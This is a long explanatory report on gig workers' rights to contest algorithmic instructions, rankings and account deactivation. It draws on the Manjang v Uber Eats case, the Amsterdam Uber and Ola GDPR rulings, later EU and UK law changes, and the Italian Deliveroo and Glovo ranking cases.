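# Workers' rights to contest automated instructions and account deactivation

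## How software directs and removes workers, and what it means to contest it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's tasks: assigning work, pricing it, monitoring it, and rating and disciplining the people who do it. It spread first on digital labour platforms, businesses such as Uber and Deliveroo that organise paid work by individuals through an app or website. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 1 December 2026) cites a Council of the EU figure of about 43 million people working through apps in the European Union. When a platform ends a worker's access to an account, usually called deactivation, it also ends the work. A suspension removes access temporarily, and a restriction removes only part of it. Contesting such a decision means obtaining the reasons for it, answering them, and having someone with the power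 to change it decide again.

### One courier's account

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier of African descent, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. From August 2020, Uber checked couriers' identities by asking them for selfies. Either Microsoft's facial recognition software or a panel of human reviewers compared each selfie with the photo on the courier's account. The Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2022) records his almost hour-by-hour account of what happened next.

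At 9.13 p.m. on 30 April 2021, Uber Eats emailed Manjang that it had suspended him permanently for sharing his account. At 11.56 p.m. it gave a different reason in a second message: he had failed a facial recognition check. Manjang replied that he had not shared his account and that the algorithm looked racist. Just before nine the next morning, the company repeated that it was ending the relationship, this time because of continued mismatches between photos. He asked for a person to review the photos. Two hours later, an agent called Ken assured him that Uber would never discriminate. Uber would not phone him or change its decision.

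On 1 October 2021 he brought claims of indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation (the British legal term for punishing someone who complains of discrimination). Uber had restored his account on 16 September but had not told him.

In its defence, Uber gave an explanation closer to the first email than to the messages that followed. It argued that its software had never rejected the driver's face, and that he had chosen the computer check 36 times between September 2020 and April 2021 and passed every time. Uber said human reviewers had made the error on 1 December 2020, when they decided that one selfie did not match. When Uber later recovered the picture, it was dark but probably showed him. According to Uber, four log-in attempts on 28 and 29 April triggered his removal, because their places and times suggested that more than one person was using the account. After the case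 ended, Uber still maintained that automated facial verification was not the reason he lost access, in a statement reproduced in theHRDIRECTOR's *Uber Eats driver receives payout discriminatory AI facial recognition checks*.

Judge A. Frazer refused to strike out the claim. *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim* (Moss, 2024) reported on 26 March 2024, about eight months before the scheduled final hearing, that Uber had settled for an undisclosed sum. No tribunal decided whose account was true, so the case does not prove that biased software caused Manjang to lose his work. But both sides accepted that Uber had not given him the correct reasons at the time. He spent the night trying to prove that his face matched, although Uber later said the trigger was his log-ins.

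### One delivery, step by step

Software of this kind is involved at several points in an ordinary delivery. The delivery starts with an offer on the courier's phone, showing a pick-up point, a destination and a price. Software has already determined who sees the offer and what it pays. Stichting WIE International, a Dutch foundation bringing a collective claim for Uber drivers in up to seven countries, alleges that an opaque automated system determines both for passenger rides. The courier can turn the offer down, so it is not yet an instruction, and the price is one of its terms.

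Once the courier accepts, the app supplies a route and a deadline. These are automated instructions, meaning directions about what to do, where, how or how fast that software issues without a person choosing them. *Emerging Technology and Labour Exploitation* (Pandya and Storm, 2026), a briefing for Britain's labour-abuse authority, describes warehouse, delivery and logistics workers whose employers also track walking speed, scanning rates, route efficiency and idle time as they work. Many of these workers said they felt pressure to skip breaks or work at unsafe speeds to avoid an automated penalty. A deadline can therefore work as an instruction to hurry, even if no message says so.

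After the drop-off, the worker receives a rating and sometimes a fraud flag. A rating is only a measurement until the platform uses it to allocate work. A bad rating then costs the worker money and becomes a sanction. A fraud flag is an accusation that the worker may not know about. Manjang's four log-ins produced one. Warnings and deactivations are clearly sanctions. Under the rules Uber described to the tribunal, it messaged couriers who failed a first identity check to ask whether a substitute had been doing the work. Any later failure led to deactivation unless an appeal succeeded.

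### Declining, refusing, leaving, appealing

A courier might decline an offer because the trip is long and the fee is low. Or she might accept it and then refuse an instruction on the way, such as to take an unlit fast road. If the road ices over, she might withdraw from danger. Many legal systems give workers the right to leave work that they reasonably believe poses a serious and imminent danger, without a penalty for leaving. If the platform suspends her the next day, she might challenge the sanction.

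Most laws described as a right to contest algorithms deal with that last situation, the challenge after the event. That right does not cover the other situations. A reviewer who hears an appeal normally asks whether the platform applied its rules correctly, so if the rules penalise refusals, a courier who refused will lose even a fair appeal. Someone on an icy road also needs to know right away whether she may stop, and she can't learn that from an appeal that might restore her account a month later.

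A worker may also have no decision to appeal. Suppose a platform shows each order first to the couriers with the highest scores and deducts points for every declined order. A courier who turns down a job in a storm keeps her account and receives no warning, but over the next week she gets fewer and worse offers. She can't easily tell whether her rank has dropped or the week is slow. Any penalty for using a right is adverse treatment, whether the worker is dismissed or offered less work, but a law that covers only deactivation won't protect her from being offered less work.

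It is hard to establish from outside how often platforms do this. Pandya and Storm warn that workers who raise safety concerns or query their pay may find that software has moved them to less desirable shifts without any human decision, but they do not measure how common this is. There is better evidence that workers fear being penalized. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries told researchers they accepted unsafe rides because declining could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts. Human Rights Watch's *AI Already Runs the Gig Economy* describes delivery workers in Gulf countries who cycled in extreme heat because they felt they could not afford to refuse orders. Such interviews can't show how a ranking formula treats a refusal, but they do show that workers act as if it will count against them, which is nearly as bad for safety.

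### Why employment status comes first

Employment status is the legal classification of a worker as an employee, self-employed or something in between, and in most countries it determines who can use the rules on dismissal and safety. In theory, a self-employed person runs a business, chooses the jobs and carries the risks, so a client who stops offering work has not dismissed them. Some laws also protect contractors. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions about both contractors and employees. Even so, status comes up in most disputes. In Manjang's case, the parties agreed that the tribunal would have to rule on his status, but the case settled before it did.

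Law360's *Uber Must Produce Docs In Cal/OSHA Probe Of Driver's Death* reports that a California appeals court ordered Uber to comply with a state safety agency's demand for information about an Uber Eats driver's fatal fall. The agency could ask for records on whether the driver might count as an employee.

In the Netherlands, the trade union FNV sought a ruling on the employment status of all Uber drivers. It won in September 2021, when the Amsterdam District Court ruled that the drivers were employees. The court regarded algorithmic management as a "modern relationship of authority", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam court rules in favour of employee status Uber* (2021). On 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, following a February 2025 decision by the Dutch Supreme Court. Mondaq's *The Uber puzzle* summarises the Supreme Court's holding that no single indicator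 of employment outranks the others and that two drivers doing identical tasks may have different status.

The appeal judges could not say which Uber drivers were employees, because the drivers varied too much and there was too little information about individuals and subgroups. FNV's general claims failed mainly for that reason, as the law firm act legal's *Uber drivers are not automatically employees* explains. The judges did hold that the drivers who had joined the appeal on Uber's side were self-employed. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) lists the factors that counted: investment in their own cars, control over their hours, discretion to accept or reject rides, financial risk, and work for several platforms. Other drivers could still show, on their own facts, that they are employees. DutchNews.nl's *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules* (2026) reported at the time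 that FNV was considering a further appeal.

Discretion to reject rides is an awkward item on that list. If refusing a ride lowers a driver's rank, the driver has less freedom than it seems, yet a court can count that freedom against the status that would help protect the driver from such a penalty. It was one of several factors here, and the cars plainly mattered. Still, a platform has good reason to keep the "decline" button even if drivers are penalized for using it.

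Courts have reached different conclusions in other cases. WageIndicator's *Legal rights and the labour market in the Dutch context* notes that Dutch courts have found Deliveroo's couriers and home cleaners on the platform Helpling to be employed. In June 2026 the same Amsterdam appeal court held that people who work through Temper, a platform for temporary shifts, have agency contracts, according to Drimble's *Hof geeft vakbonden gelijk* (2026). In July 2025 France had reached a conclusion similar to the Uber ruling, write Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri in *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). New Zealand's Supreme Court upheld employee status for four Uber drivers in November 2025, and Parliament then changed the law in a way that limits such challenges. In August 2026 the drivers' union agreed a process for Uber to make confidential offers to more than 1,600 claimants. Workers First Union's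 *Employment Issues* (2026) defends the agreement as the best outcome available.

The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as independent contractors. The EU addresses this with a presumption of employment that the platform must rebut. Without that presumption, a worker who wants to contest a deactivation may first have to prove in a separate case that she is an employee.

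### What a working right to contest contains

A law can give workers a right to contest that is of no use to someone in Manjang's position. Eight questions help determine whether a given law would have helped him.

- Does the worker get notice before the account closes? Manjang got an email saying that it had closed. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* singles this out: nobody had made him aware that deactivation was under way.
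- Are the reasons true, and specific enough to answer? A courier who hears that his photos do not match can send better photos. That does nothing about a suspicion over log-ins.
- Can the worker see the evidence? In February 2022 Manjang's lawyers asked for the checks' pass rates, the details of the unusual log-ins and the names of those who had decided. Uber sent some material in March and photographs in April, while maintaining that it had no duty to disclose anything at that stage. At the hearing in May the judge still had no document about the log-ins.
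- Does a person with authority look at the case? Uber told BBC News, for *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, that its checks include "robust human review". In its defence to the tribunal it conceded that Manjang's complaint had gone to a support team with no access to the facial verification records, and that this team never passed it to the independent reviewers.
- Is there a deadline for the answer? Manjang's account stayed closed for four and a half months.
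- What does the worker live on meanwhile? A courier without an account gets no orders. Reinstatement gives back the account, but the lost earnings come back only if some rule says so.
- Can the worker reach an outside tribunal, and afford it? Manjang had funding from the equality commission and from his union, and said he could not have brought the case otherwise. Uber was still trying to have the claim struck out in September 2023, almost two years after he filed it, as the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd* (2023) records, and the final hearing was to last 17 days. Material from the Discrimination Law Association's *DLA Conference AI and equality law* includes a warning that large companies may take every legal point in order to price the other side out. Employment tribunals, it adds, do not award costs to the winner.
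- Does the law forbid retaliation, including the quiet kind? Uber admitted that Manjang's messages alleging racial bias were legally protected complaints, and denied punishing him for them. That protection covers people who complain of discrimination. A courier who had simply refused a dangerous route could not have relied on it.

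## The Uber and Ola cases in Amsterdam: when human review is only symbolic

In the Manjang case, Uber argued in its defence that human reviewers, not software, had wrongly rejected his selfie. That argument can matter a great deal under the GDPR, because its strongest protections against automated decisions apply only where no person had a meaningful part. Drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that operated in Britain at the time, spent three years in the Amsterdam courts disputing how much human involvement counts as meaningful. Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but they sued in Amsterdam because Dutch subsidiaries of both companies handled their data.

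### How Article 22 works

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

A driver who relies on Article 22 of the GDPR must first identify a decision, a term the regulation doesn't define. Closing an account obviously qualifies, but it is less clear whether matching a driver with a passenger does, or calculating a score that someone else then uses. The driver must then show that the decision was solely automated. A decision still counts as solely automated if the only human involvement is someone approving whatever the screen shows. Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the driver. Docking her pay has a legal effect because it changes what the company owes her. Suspending her for a week may not change her contract, but it stops her income,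 which can be just as significant. One poor ride offer probably isn't significant enough.

Even then, the company may go ahead if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must provide suitable safeguards. The article sets no deadline for the human intervention and no standard for the reviewer to apply, and it doesn't require the company to reopen the account in the meantime.

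Article 15 adds a right of access, which lets anyone ask a company for the personal data it holds on them. The company normally has a month to answer. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask whether the company makes automated decisions about them that are covered by Article 22. If it does, it must give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the significance and likely consequences of the processing. But a company can refuse to give this explanation by denying that it makes any solely automated decisions.

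### The 2021 rulings

Britain's App Drivers & Couriers Union supported the drivers, as did Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data. On 11 March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in three cases. One concerned Uber's deactivations, another concerned how Uber matched and rated its drivers and set prices, and the third concerned Ola.

The deactivation case had four claimants, three from the UK and one from Lisbon. Uber had accused one driver of irregular trips associated with fraud and another of using software to manipulate the driver app, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The drivers complained that they got no further explanation and no appeal. When the case began, the law firm Ropes & Gray noted Uber's position that it closed accounts only after specialists had reviewed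 them manually. Uber told the court that its software flagged possible fraud to an "Operational Risk team", and that two members of the team had to agree before it deactivated anyone, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*.

The court accepted Uber's description of its reviewers without testing whether it was true, so Article 22 did not apply. EU Law Analysis (2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat one side's statement as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested this one. It's hard to see how they could have, since they had never met the reviewers or seen them work. Vice reported that Uber had to share the data behind two of the suspensions but did not have to pay damages.

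One of the Ola drivers did better. Ola's system classed some journeys as invalid and deducted money from the driver's earnings, and Ola's own explanation of the process showed that no person was involved before the deduction. The court therefore held that this was a solely automated decision affecting the driver's contractual rights, so Ola could use it only if the contract made it necessary. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, said he knew of no earlier case where a court had found that workers were subject to automated decisions under Article 22. UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* reports that Ola also had to hand over the data behind its "fraud probability score" and behind an earnings profile that influenced who got work.

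Ola had also objected that the drivers were abusing the right of access. The drivers wanted the data partly to establish their employment status and build bargaining power, and Ola argued that data protection law was not meant for that. The court ruled that people need no reason to ask for their data and that having another use for it is not abuse.

In a separate judgment, made public in April 2021, the court declared that Uber's deactivations were solely automated, annulled them and ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week. This was a default judgment, because Uber had not appeared to defend the claim. Dutch courts normally grant an undefended claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, so the judge did not weigh any evidence about Uber's reviewers. Neither Uber ruling is good evidence of how the company really deactivated accounts. The same court treated the deactivations as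 human decisions in one case and automated decisions in the other, each time because one side had not answered the other's account.

### What the reviewers in Kraków did

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided all three March cases on 4 April 2023, and the drivers won most of what they asked for. This time, what Uber could prove about its reviewers affected the outcome.

Uber said that at least one member of its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated each case after a fraud signal. The drivers were notified that Uber had closed their accounts for fraud, but nobody had contacted them or heard their side. The court found nothing to show that the team's work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that part of the reasoning was the lack of examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a temporarily blocked driver and used the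 conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

The objection, then, was to what the reviewers appeared to do with a case. Requiring a second reviewer to agree adds little protection if both look at the same signal and neither asks the driver about it. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* also concludes that the reviewer must have the power to change the decision.

The court's finding was limited to these drivers and the evidence Uber presented. It did not rule that every Uber review was a sham. It held that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but that the evidence did not show a wrongful refusal for the fourth.

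In the matching case, British drivers had asked how Uber's "batched matching", its "upfront pricing" and its average ratings worked. Batched matching means collecting ride requests and available drivers for a moment and pairing them as a group, instead of sending each request to the nearest car. After the 2021 ruling Uber had said the court had confirmed that its dispatch system was not automated decision-making. The appeal judges took a different view. Across the Uber and Ola judgments, they counted all of these as automated decisions:

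- assigning rides
- calculating prices
- rating drivers
- calculating fraud probability scores
- deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud

The first item may be more useful than the last to drivers who fear a hidden penalty for declining rides, because it lets them ask how the platform assigns work and what part their own data plays. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 entry on the matching case, the explanation has to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Drivers still see so little of the processing that they may not know what to ask for, according to a news report reposted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

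### Fraud detection and secrecy

Both companies argued that disclosing how they detect fraud would reveal trade secrets and help people get around the checks. This argument has some merit. Some drivers fake trips or use software that tampers with the app, and a driver who knows exactly how many odd trips trigger a flag can stop one short. Speed matters too, since someone using a stolen account can keep taking fares until a reviewer gets to the file. Passengers also have a privacy interest in the data. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the court in 2021 let Uber blur where trips started and ended.

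The appeal court nevertheless found it disproportionate to withhold the information, given the harm that unexplained automated dismissals and penalties do to workers, according to Jacob Turner's summary for his barristers' chambers, Fountain Court. Turner advised the drivers' lawyer, but the EU agency Eurofound's short record of the ruling agrees with him. BDK Advokati gives a slightly narrower account, in which Uber had not argued that a complete refusal was proportionate and necessary to protect its secrets. That leaves room for a company to withhold some details if it can justify each one.

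Platforms have a much stronger case for keeping thresholds secret than for withholding facts about the driver. A driver who is told only that he committed fraud doesn't know which trips to explain. If the platform tells him that it suspects three trips on a particular evening because his phone and the passenger's were in the same place before each booking, he can explain that he was driving his brother. He learns something about the system, but not how many such trips it tolerates or what else it checks.

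### A penalty, then a much larger fine

On 5 October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had still not given two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, the explanation they had won on appeal. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. The penalties were for failing to explain the drivers' dismissals, not for dismissing them. WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023) reports that the judge called the failure "serious".

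In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to France's data protection authority on behalf of more than 170 other Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the case because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for not telling drivers enough about them.

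*Automated decisions* (2026), an account by the French authority CNIL, describes the decisions the fine covers. Uber temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, in each case with a "complete absence of human intervention". The regulator therefore didn't have to decide whether a human reviewer was doing enough. It treated even temporary suspensions as significant decisions, because a blocked driver can't earn. This means a company can't get around the law by having software block an account immediately and involving a person only when the block is about to become permanent.

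Uber disputes much of this. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivation, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Uber also told the Associated Press that it had dropped the policies years ago, in a statement carried in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Uber has appealed, and there was no final ruling when the European Data Protection Board published *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* on 8 October 2026.

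The appeal could well change the amount. According to an analysis cited by the trade publication PPC Land (2026), regulators had lost or were still defending close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines they had announced. The fine does not go to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers request their data, told Reuters it was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

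### A score can be the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, has since ruled on two questions that the Amsterdam judges had to decide without its guidance. Both rulings came in cases about credit.

*SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, concerned a woman in Germany whom a lender had turned down after receiving information from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When she asked how it had scored her, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe her an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA claimed to have made no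 decision. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so companies must comply with it even if nobody objects.

Uber's defence in 2021, like SCHUFA's, was that software produced a signal and people made the decision. If the people almost always follow the signal, a driver can use *SCHUFA* to argue that the signal was the decision. It is uncertain how far this argument applies within a single company, because the Court was concerned about a gap in legal protection when one business produces a score and another acts on it. A platform that both scores and deactivates its drivers has no such gap. The ruling fits more closely where an outside firm supplies a platform with fraud or identity scores.

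*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Lawyers had argued for years over whether the GDPR contained this right, and Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (roughly, "Explain it to me one more time"), had expected the Amsterdam rulings to have large consequences for that debate.

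The explanation must also be one the person can follow, which rules out simply handing over a complex formula or an unintelligible description of every step. The Court suggested that it may help to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the outcome. A suspended driver might learn, for example, that the account would have stayed open without two cancelled trips. If a company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides, not the company, how much the person may see. A driver may therefore need a regulator or a lawsuit to get past a refusal.

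### Where the right runs out

Article 22 gives companies a reason to add a human reviewer, and adding one costs little. Since 2023, relying on a purely symbolic reviewer has been a risky defence in Amsterdam. In draft guidance in March 2025, the Dutch authority proposed that human review is sufficient only if reviewers have real authority to overrule the software and use it when the case calls for it. It is difficult for outsiders to tell whether they do. A reviewer who agrees with the software 98 times in 100 may not be checking its decisions, or the software may be good, and experiments on human overseers give reason to worry about the first possibility.

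Careful human review can also leave a driver with fewer rights than an automated decision would. Suppose a reviewer reads a driver's whole file, calls him, misunderstands his answer and closes his account. Because a person made the decision, the driver has no right under Article 22 to contest it, although he can still ask for his personal data. The EU Platform Work Directive addresses part of this problem by requiring a human to make such decisions.

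After the 2021 rulings, the drivers' organisations objected to the burden of proof: workers had to show that a decision was automated before they could demand transparency about it, even though only the company knows how it decides. The appeal court eased this burden by expecting Uber to provide evidence for its claims about the Kraków team. But a driver still has to bring the case, and these drivers had a union and a specialist non-profit supporting them. PPC Land reports that nearly two in five residents in a survey by the Dutch authority were unaware of their right to human intervention, so many people don't know they could bring a case.

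The April 2023 judgments gave drivers information. Apart from the default judgment, none of these rulings ordered Uber to put a driver back on the app. A driver can use the information to ask for reinstatement, or claim compensation under another part of the GDPR, but either means a further dispute while the account stays closed. Of the questions raised by Manjang's case, Articles 15 and 22 help most with those about reasons and evidence, and little with what a worker lives on while waiting.

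### Changes in Brussels and London

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The article now gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It would instead list the conditions under which companies may make them. The safeguards would stay. The important change is to the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. A company now has trouble arguing that automation is necessary if a person could have made the decision. Under the proposal, that would no longer count against the company, so a platform could more easily defend automatic suspensions as necessary for its contracts with drivers.

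The Commission also proposed to let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Ola made nearly the same argument in 2021 and lost. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the package would weaken the data rights of all workers in the EU.

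None of this is law yet, and the rewrite of Article 22 may not survive. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that national governments had apparently removed it from their compromise text. The governments settled their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, published the next day, covers their position on personal data, cookies and AI training but not automated decisions, so the March draft is the best guide to what governments want. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could begin. The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

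Britain, which kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU, has already changed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Companies no longer need to fit a solely automated decision into one of the old exceptions. They can generally make one on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, except a new category of "recognised" legitimate interests. Afterwards they must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act keeps a tighter rule for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, so it would still restrict a platform that removed a courier solely because facial recognition software had rejected the courier's selfie.

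The Act also addresses the issue in the Amsterdam cases by defining a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging that must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. This is clearer than the old wording, but a London driver suspended by software for suspected fraud is now in a weaker position than one in Lisbon. The Lisbon driver can argue that Uber was not allowed to leave the decision to software at all, while the London driver will usually have to accept that it was and ask for a person to look at the decision afterwards.

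## Deliveroo and Glovo in Italy: ranking systems that penalise absence and refusal

Unlike the Amsterdam drivers, whose accounts Uber closed on a specific day, Deliveroo's riders in Italy faced a penalty that left their accounts open. Until November 2020, a rider who missed a booked shift could keep working, but the next Monday she might find that other riders had already taken most of the following week's shifts. Three unions from the CGIL confederation sued over this in December 2019. On 31 December 2020 the Tribunale di Bologna (2020), the city's court of first instance, declared the booking system discriminatory. The ruling was probably the first in Europe on discrimination by algorithm, according to the law journal article *Discriminazioni algoritmiche e forme di discriminazione* (2021).

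### How riders booked their shifts

Every Monday, Deliveroo opened a calendar in which riders could book sessions for the following week. The 15 per cent of riders with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next 25 per cent from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m. The later groups could book only the sessions that remained.

Two scores determined a rider's group. Reliability measured how often, over his last 14 working days, he turned up for the sessions he had booked. He had to log in within 15 minutes of the start, which the app allowed only inside the delivery zone. Participation measured how often he was available at the busiest times, 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. A rider who went on strike on a Saturday night could therefore lose points on both.

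Antonio Prisco, a rider who testified for the unions, had been in all three groups. He estimated that riders in the first could book as many as 40 hours a week, those in the second 13 to 17, and those in the third one or two. He said that cancelling weekend sessions at less than a day's notice had once cut his reliability from 86 to 81 per cent and moved him from the second group to the third. These figures come only from his testimony, but Deliveroo's witness agreed that booking early gave riders more choice.

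Deliveroo never disclosed its formula, so this example is only illustrative. Suppose a rider works one eight-hour shift a day, five days a week, and books at 11 a.m. She has attended all of her last 14 shifts, so her reliability is 100 per cent. If she then misses one because of a fever, her reliability falls to 13 out of 14, or about 93 per cent. If the last rider to qualify for the 11 a.m. group has 95 per cent, she now has to book at 3 p.m. On Prisco's estimates, that might leave her two shifts a week instead of five.

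Her score also takes longer to recover, because the missed shift drops out only after she has worked another 14 days. That takes seven weeks at two shifts a week, compared with just under three weeks at five.

### Deliveroo's defence

Deliveroo first argued that there was nothing left to decide, because it had opened the calendar to all riders on the same terms since 2 November 2020. Judge Chiara Zompì proceeded with the case because the unions also wanted a declaration and damages, and Deliveroo still denied any wrongdoing.

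The company said its riders were self-employed and did not have to use the booking system, since they could log in without a booking if a zone had room. It also said that late cancellations did not affect their statistics, and that a rider who was ill or wanted to strike could log in and deliver nothing.

Deliveroo's own documents undermined much of this. Its website warned riders that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower their statistics. Prisco said he had never found a free session without booking. Logging in without delivering anything did not help sick riders, who would have to travel to the delivery zone to do it. Strikers could avoid the penalty by cancelling a day ahead, but Deliveroo would then have time to replace them and the strike would achieve nothing.

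Deliveroo also argued that its system was neutral because it took no account of why a rider was absent. Zompì saw this as the problem, since indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. Italy's highest court had already held that the "personal beliefs" protected by discrimination law include union activity. A system that treated a striker like someone who had skipped work for a trivial reason therefore penalised the striker for using a constitutional right.

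She also found that Deliveroo could take the reasons for an absence into account when it wanted to. It already corrected riders' statistics when an accident kept them from their next shift or when a crash of its site stopped them from logging in. It had chosen not to do so for riders who were on strike, ill or looking after a sick child.

A company can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Deliveroo might have been able to justify its system by its need for riders on Saturday nights, when customers order dinner. But the judge found that the company had mostly repeated that its riders were self-employed. She objected that riders had no way to excuse an absence, even if they could prove a reason that the law protects. She did not object to rewarding riders who cancelled early.

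The court awarded the unions €50,000 in damages, plus costs. It ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. Deliveroo had already dropped the ranking system, so the court could not order the company to stop using it. The riders who had lost shifts received no money.

Commentators often call the ranking system "Frank", for example in Fondazione Marco Biagi's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* and Purificato's *Behind the Scenes of Deliveroo's Algorithm*. But Deliveroo told the court that Frank was a separate algorithm for assigning orders. The ruling concerns only the booking system.

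### Why discrimination law worked here

Discrimination law let the court consider how the ranking affected riders' future work, and it let the unions sue without naming any rider who had lost shifts. A law on deactivation would not have helped these riders, because none of them needed an account restored. Once the unions had produced enough evidence to suggest discrimination, Deliveroo had to disprove it. Its failure to explain its formula counted against it, whereas in Amsterdam in 2021 missing information had counted against the drivers.

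The judge also did not have to settle whether the riders were employees, because Article 47-quinquies of Italy's Legislative Decree 81/2015 extends discrimination law to self-employed delivery riders. A month earlier, a tribunal in Palermo had considered that question. According to Bollettino ADAPT's *Algoritmi e lavoro tramite piattaforma digitale* (2021), the Palermo case concerned whether algorithms limit riders' freedom to decide if and when they work, since such limits would make the platform look more like an employer.

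Discrimination law helps a rider only if it protects her reason for being absent. Strikers qualified, and Zompì applied the same reasoning to illness, disability and childcare. A rider who turns down a trip on her own because the fee is too low or the road looks dangerous does not obviously belong to a protected group. A separate rule in Article 47-quinquies is closer to her situation, since it forbids platforms to exclude riders or reduce their work opportunities because they did not accept a job. The Bologna judge did not rely on it. Deliveroo's contract already let riders who had logged in refuse any order, and the dispute was about shifts they had booked and missed.

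Letting riders excuse their absences also has a practical drawback. The platform needs to know the reason, so riders have to tell it about their health or their union activity, which some would reasonably prefer not to do. Opening the calendar to everyone at once, as Deliveroo eventually did, avoids this problem.

### Glovo's excellence score

Foodinho, which runs the delivery app Glovo in Italy, also ranked its riders. The Italian data protection authority (the Garante) inspected Foodinho in 2022 and 2023. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) records how Foodinho said its "excellence score" worked.

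The score covered a rider's last 28 days on the platform, with recent days counting for more. Its four parts had different weights in each city. In Florence they were:

- number of orders delivered: 45 per cent
- customer ratings: 33 per cent
- work during the six busiest hours of the week: 17 per cent
- booked slots the rider missed: 5 per cent

Foodinho's system was more lenient than Deliveroo's. Missed slots had a small weight, and riders could cancel without penalty until a minute before the start. But Foodinho also stretched the scores within each city to fit a scale from 0 to 5, which could make small differences look large. If scores in a city ranged from 4 to 5, a rider with 4.5 would end up with 2.5.

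Foodinho told the inspectors that it never deactivated riders or excluded them from slots for declining work. It also said that reassigning an order to someone else did not affect the first rider's score or the orders he was offered later. The software listed "Many reassignments" and "Bad rating" as possible reasons for blocking an account. When the inspectors asked about them, Foodinho said it did not use either in Italy and had asked its Spanish parent company to switch them off.

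Even if all of this is true, refusing orders could still lower a rider's score. Suppose a rider in Florence turns down a long trip and waits 20 minutes for the next offer. He may finish the evening with fewer deliveries. Deliveries are the largest part of his score, so it could fall even if the software does not record the refusal. A ban on penalties for refusing work would have to cover this kind of indirect effect, which is much harder to prove than a rule that deducts points.

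### Sebastian Galassi's account

The Garante began its inquiry after press reports about Sebastian Galassi, a rider who was fatally injured in a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery for Glovo. After his death, his account received an automated message saying that it had been deactivated.

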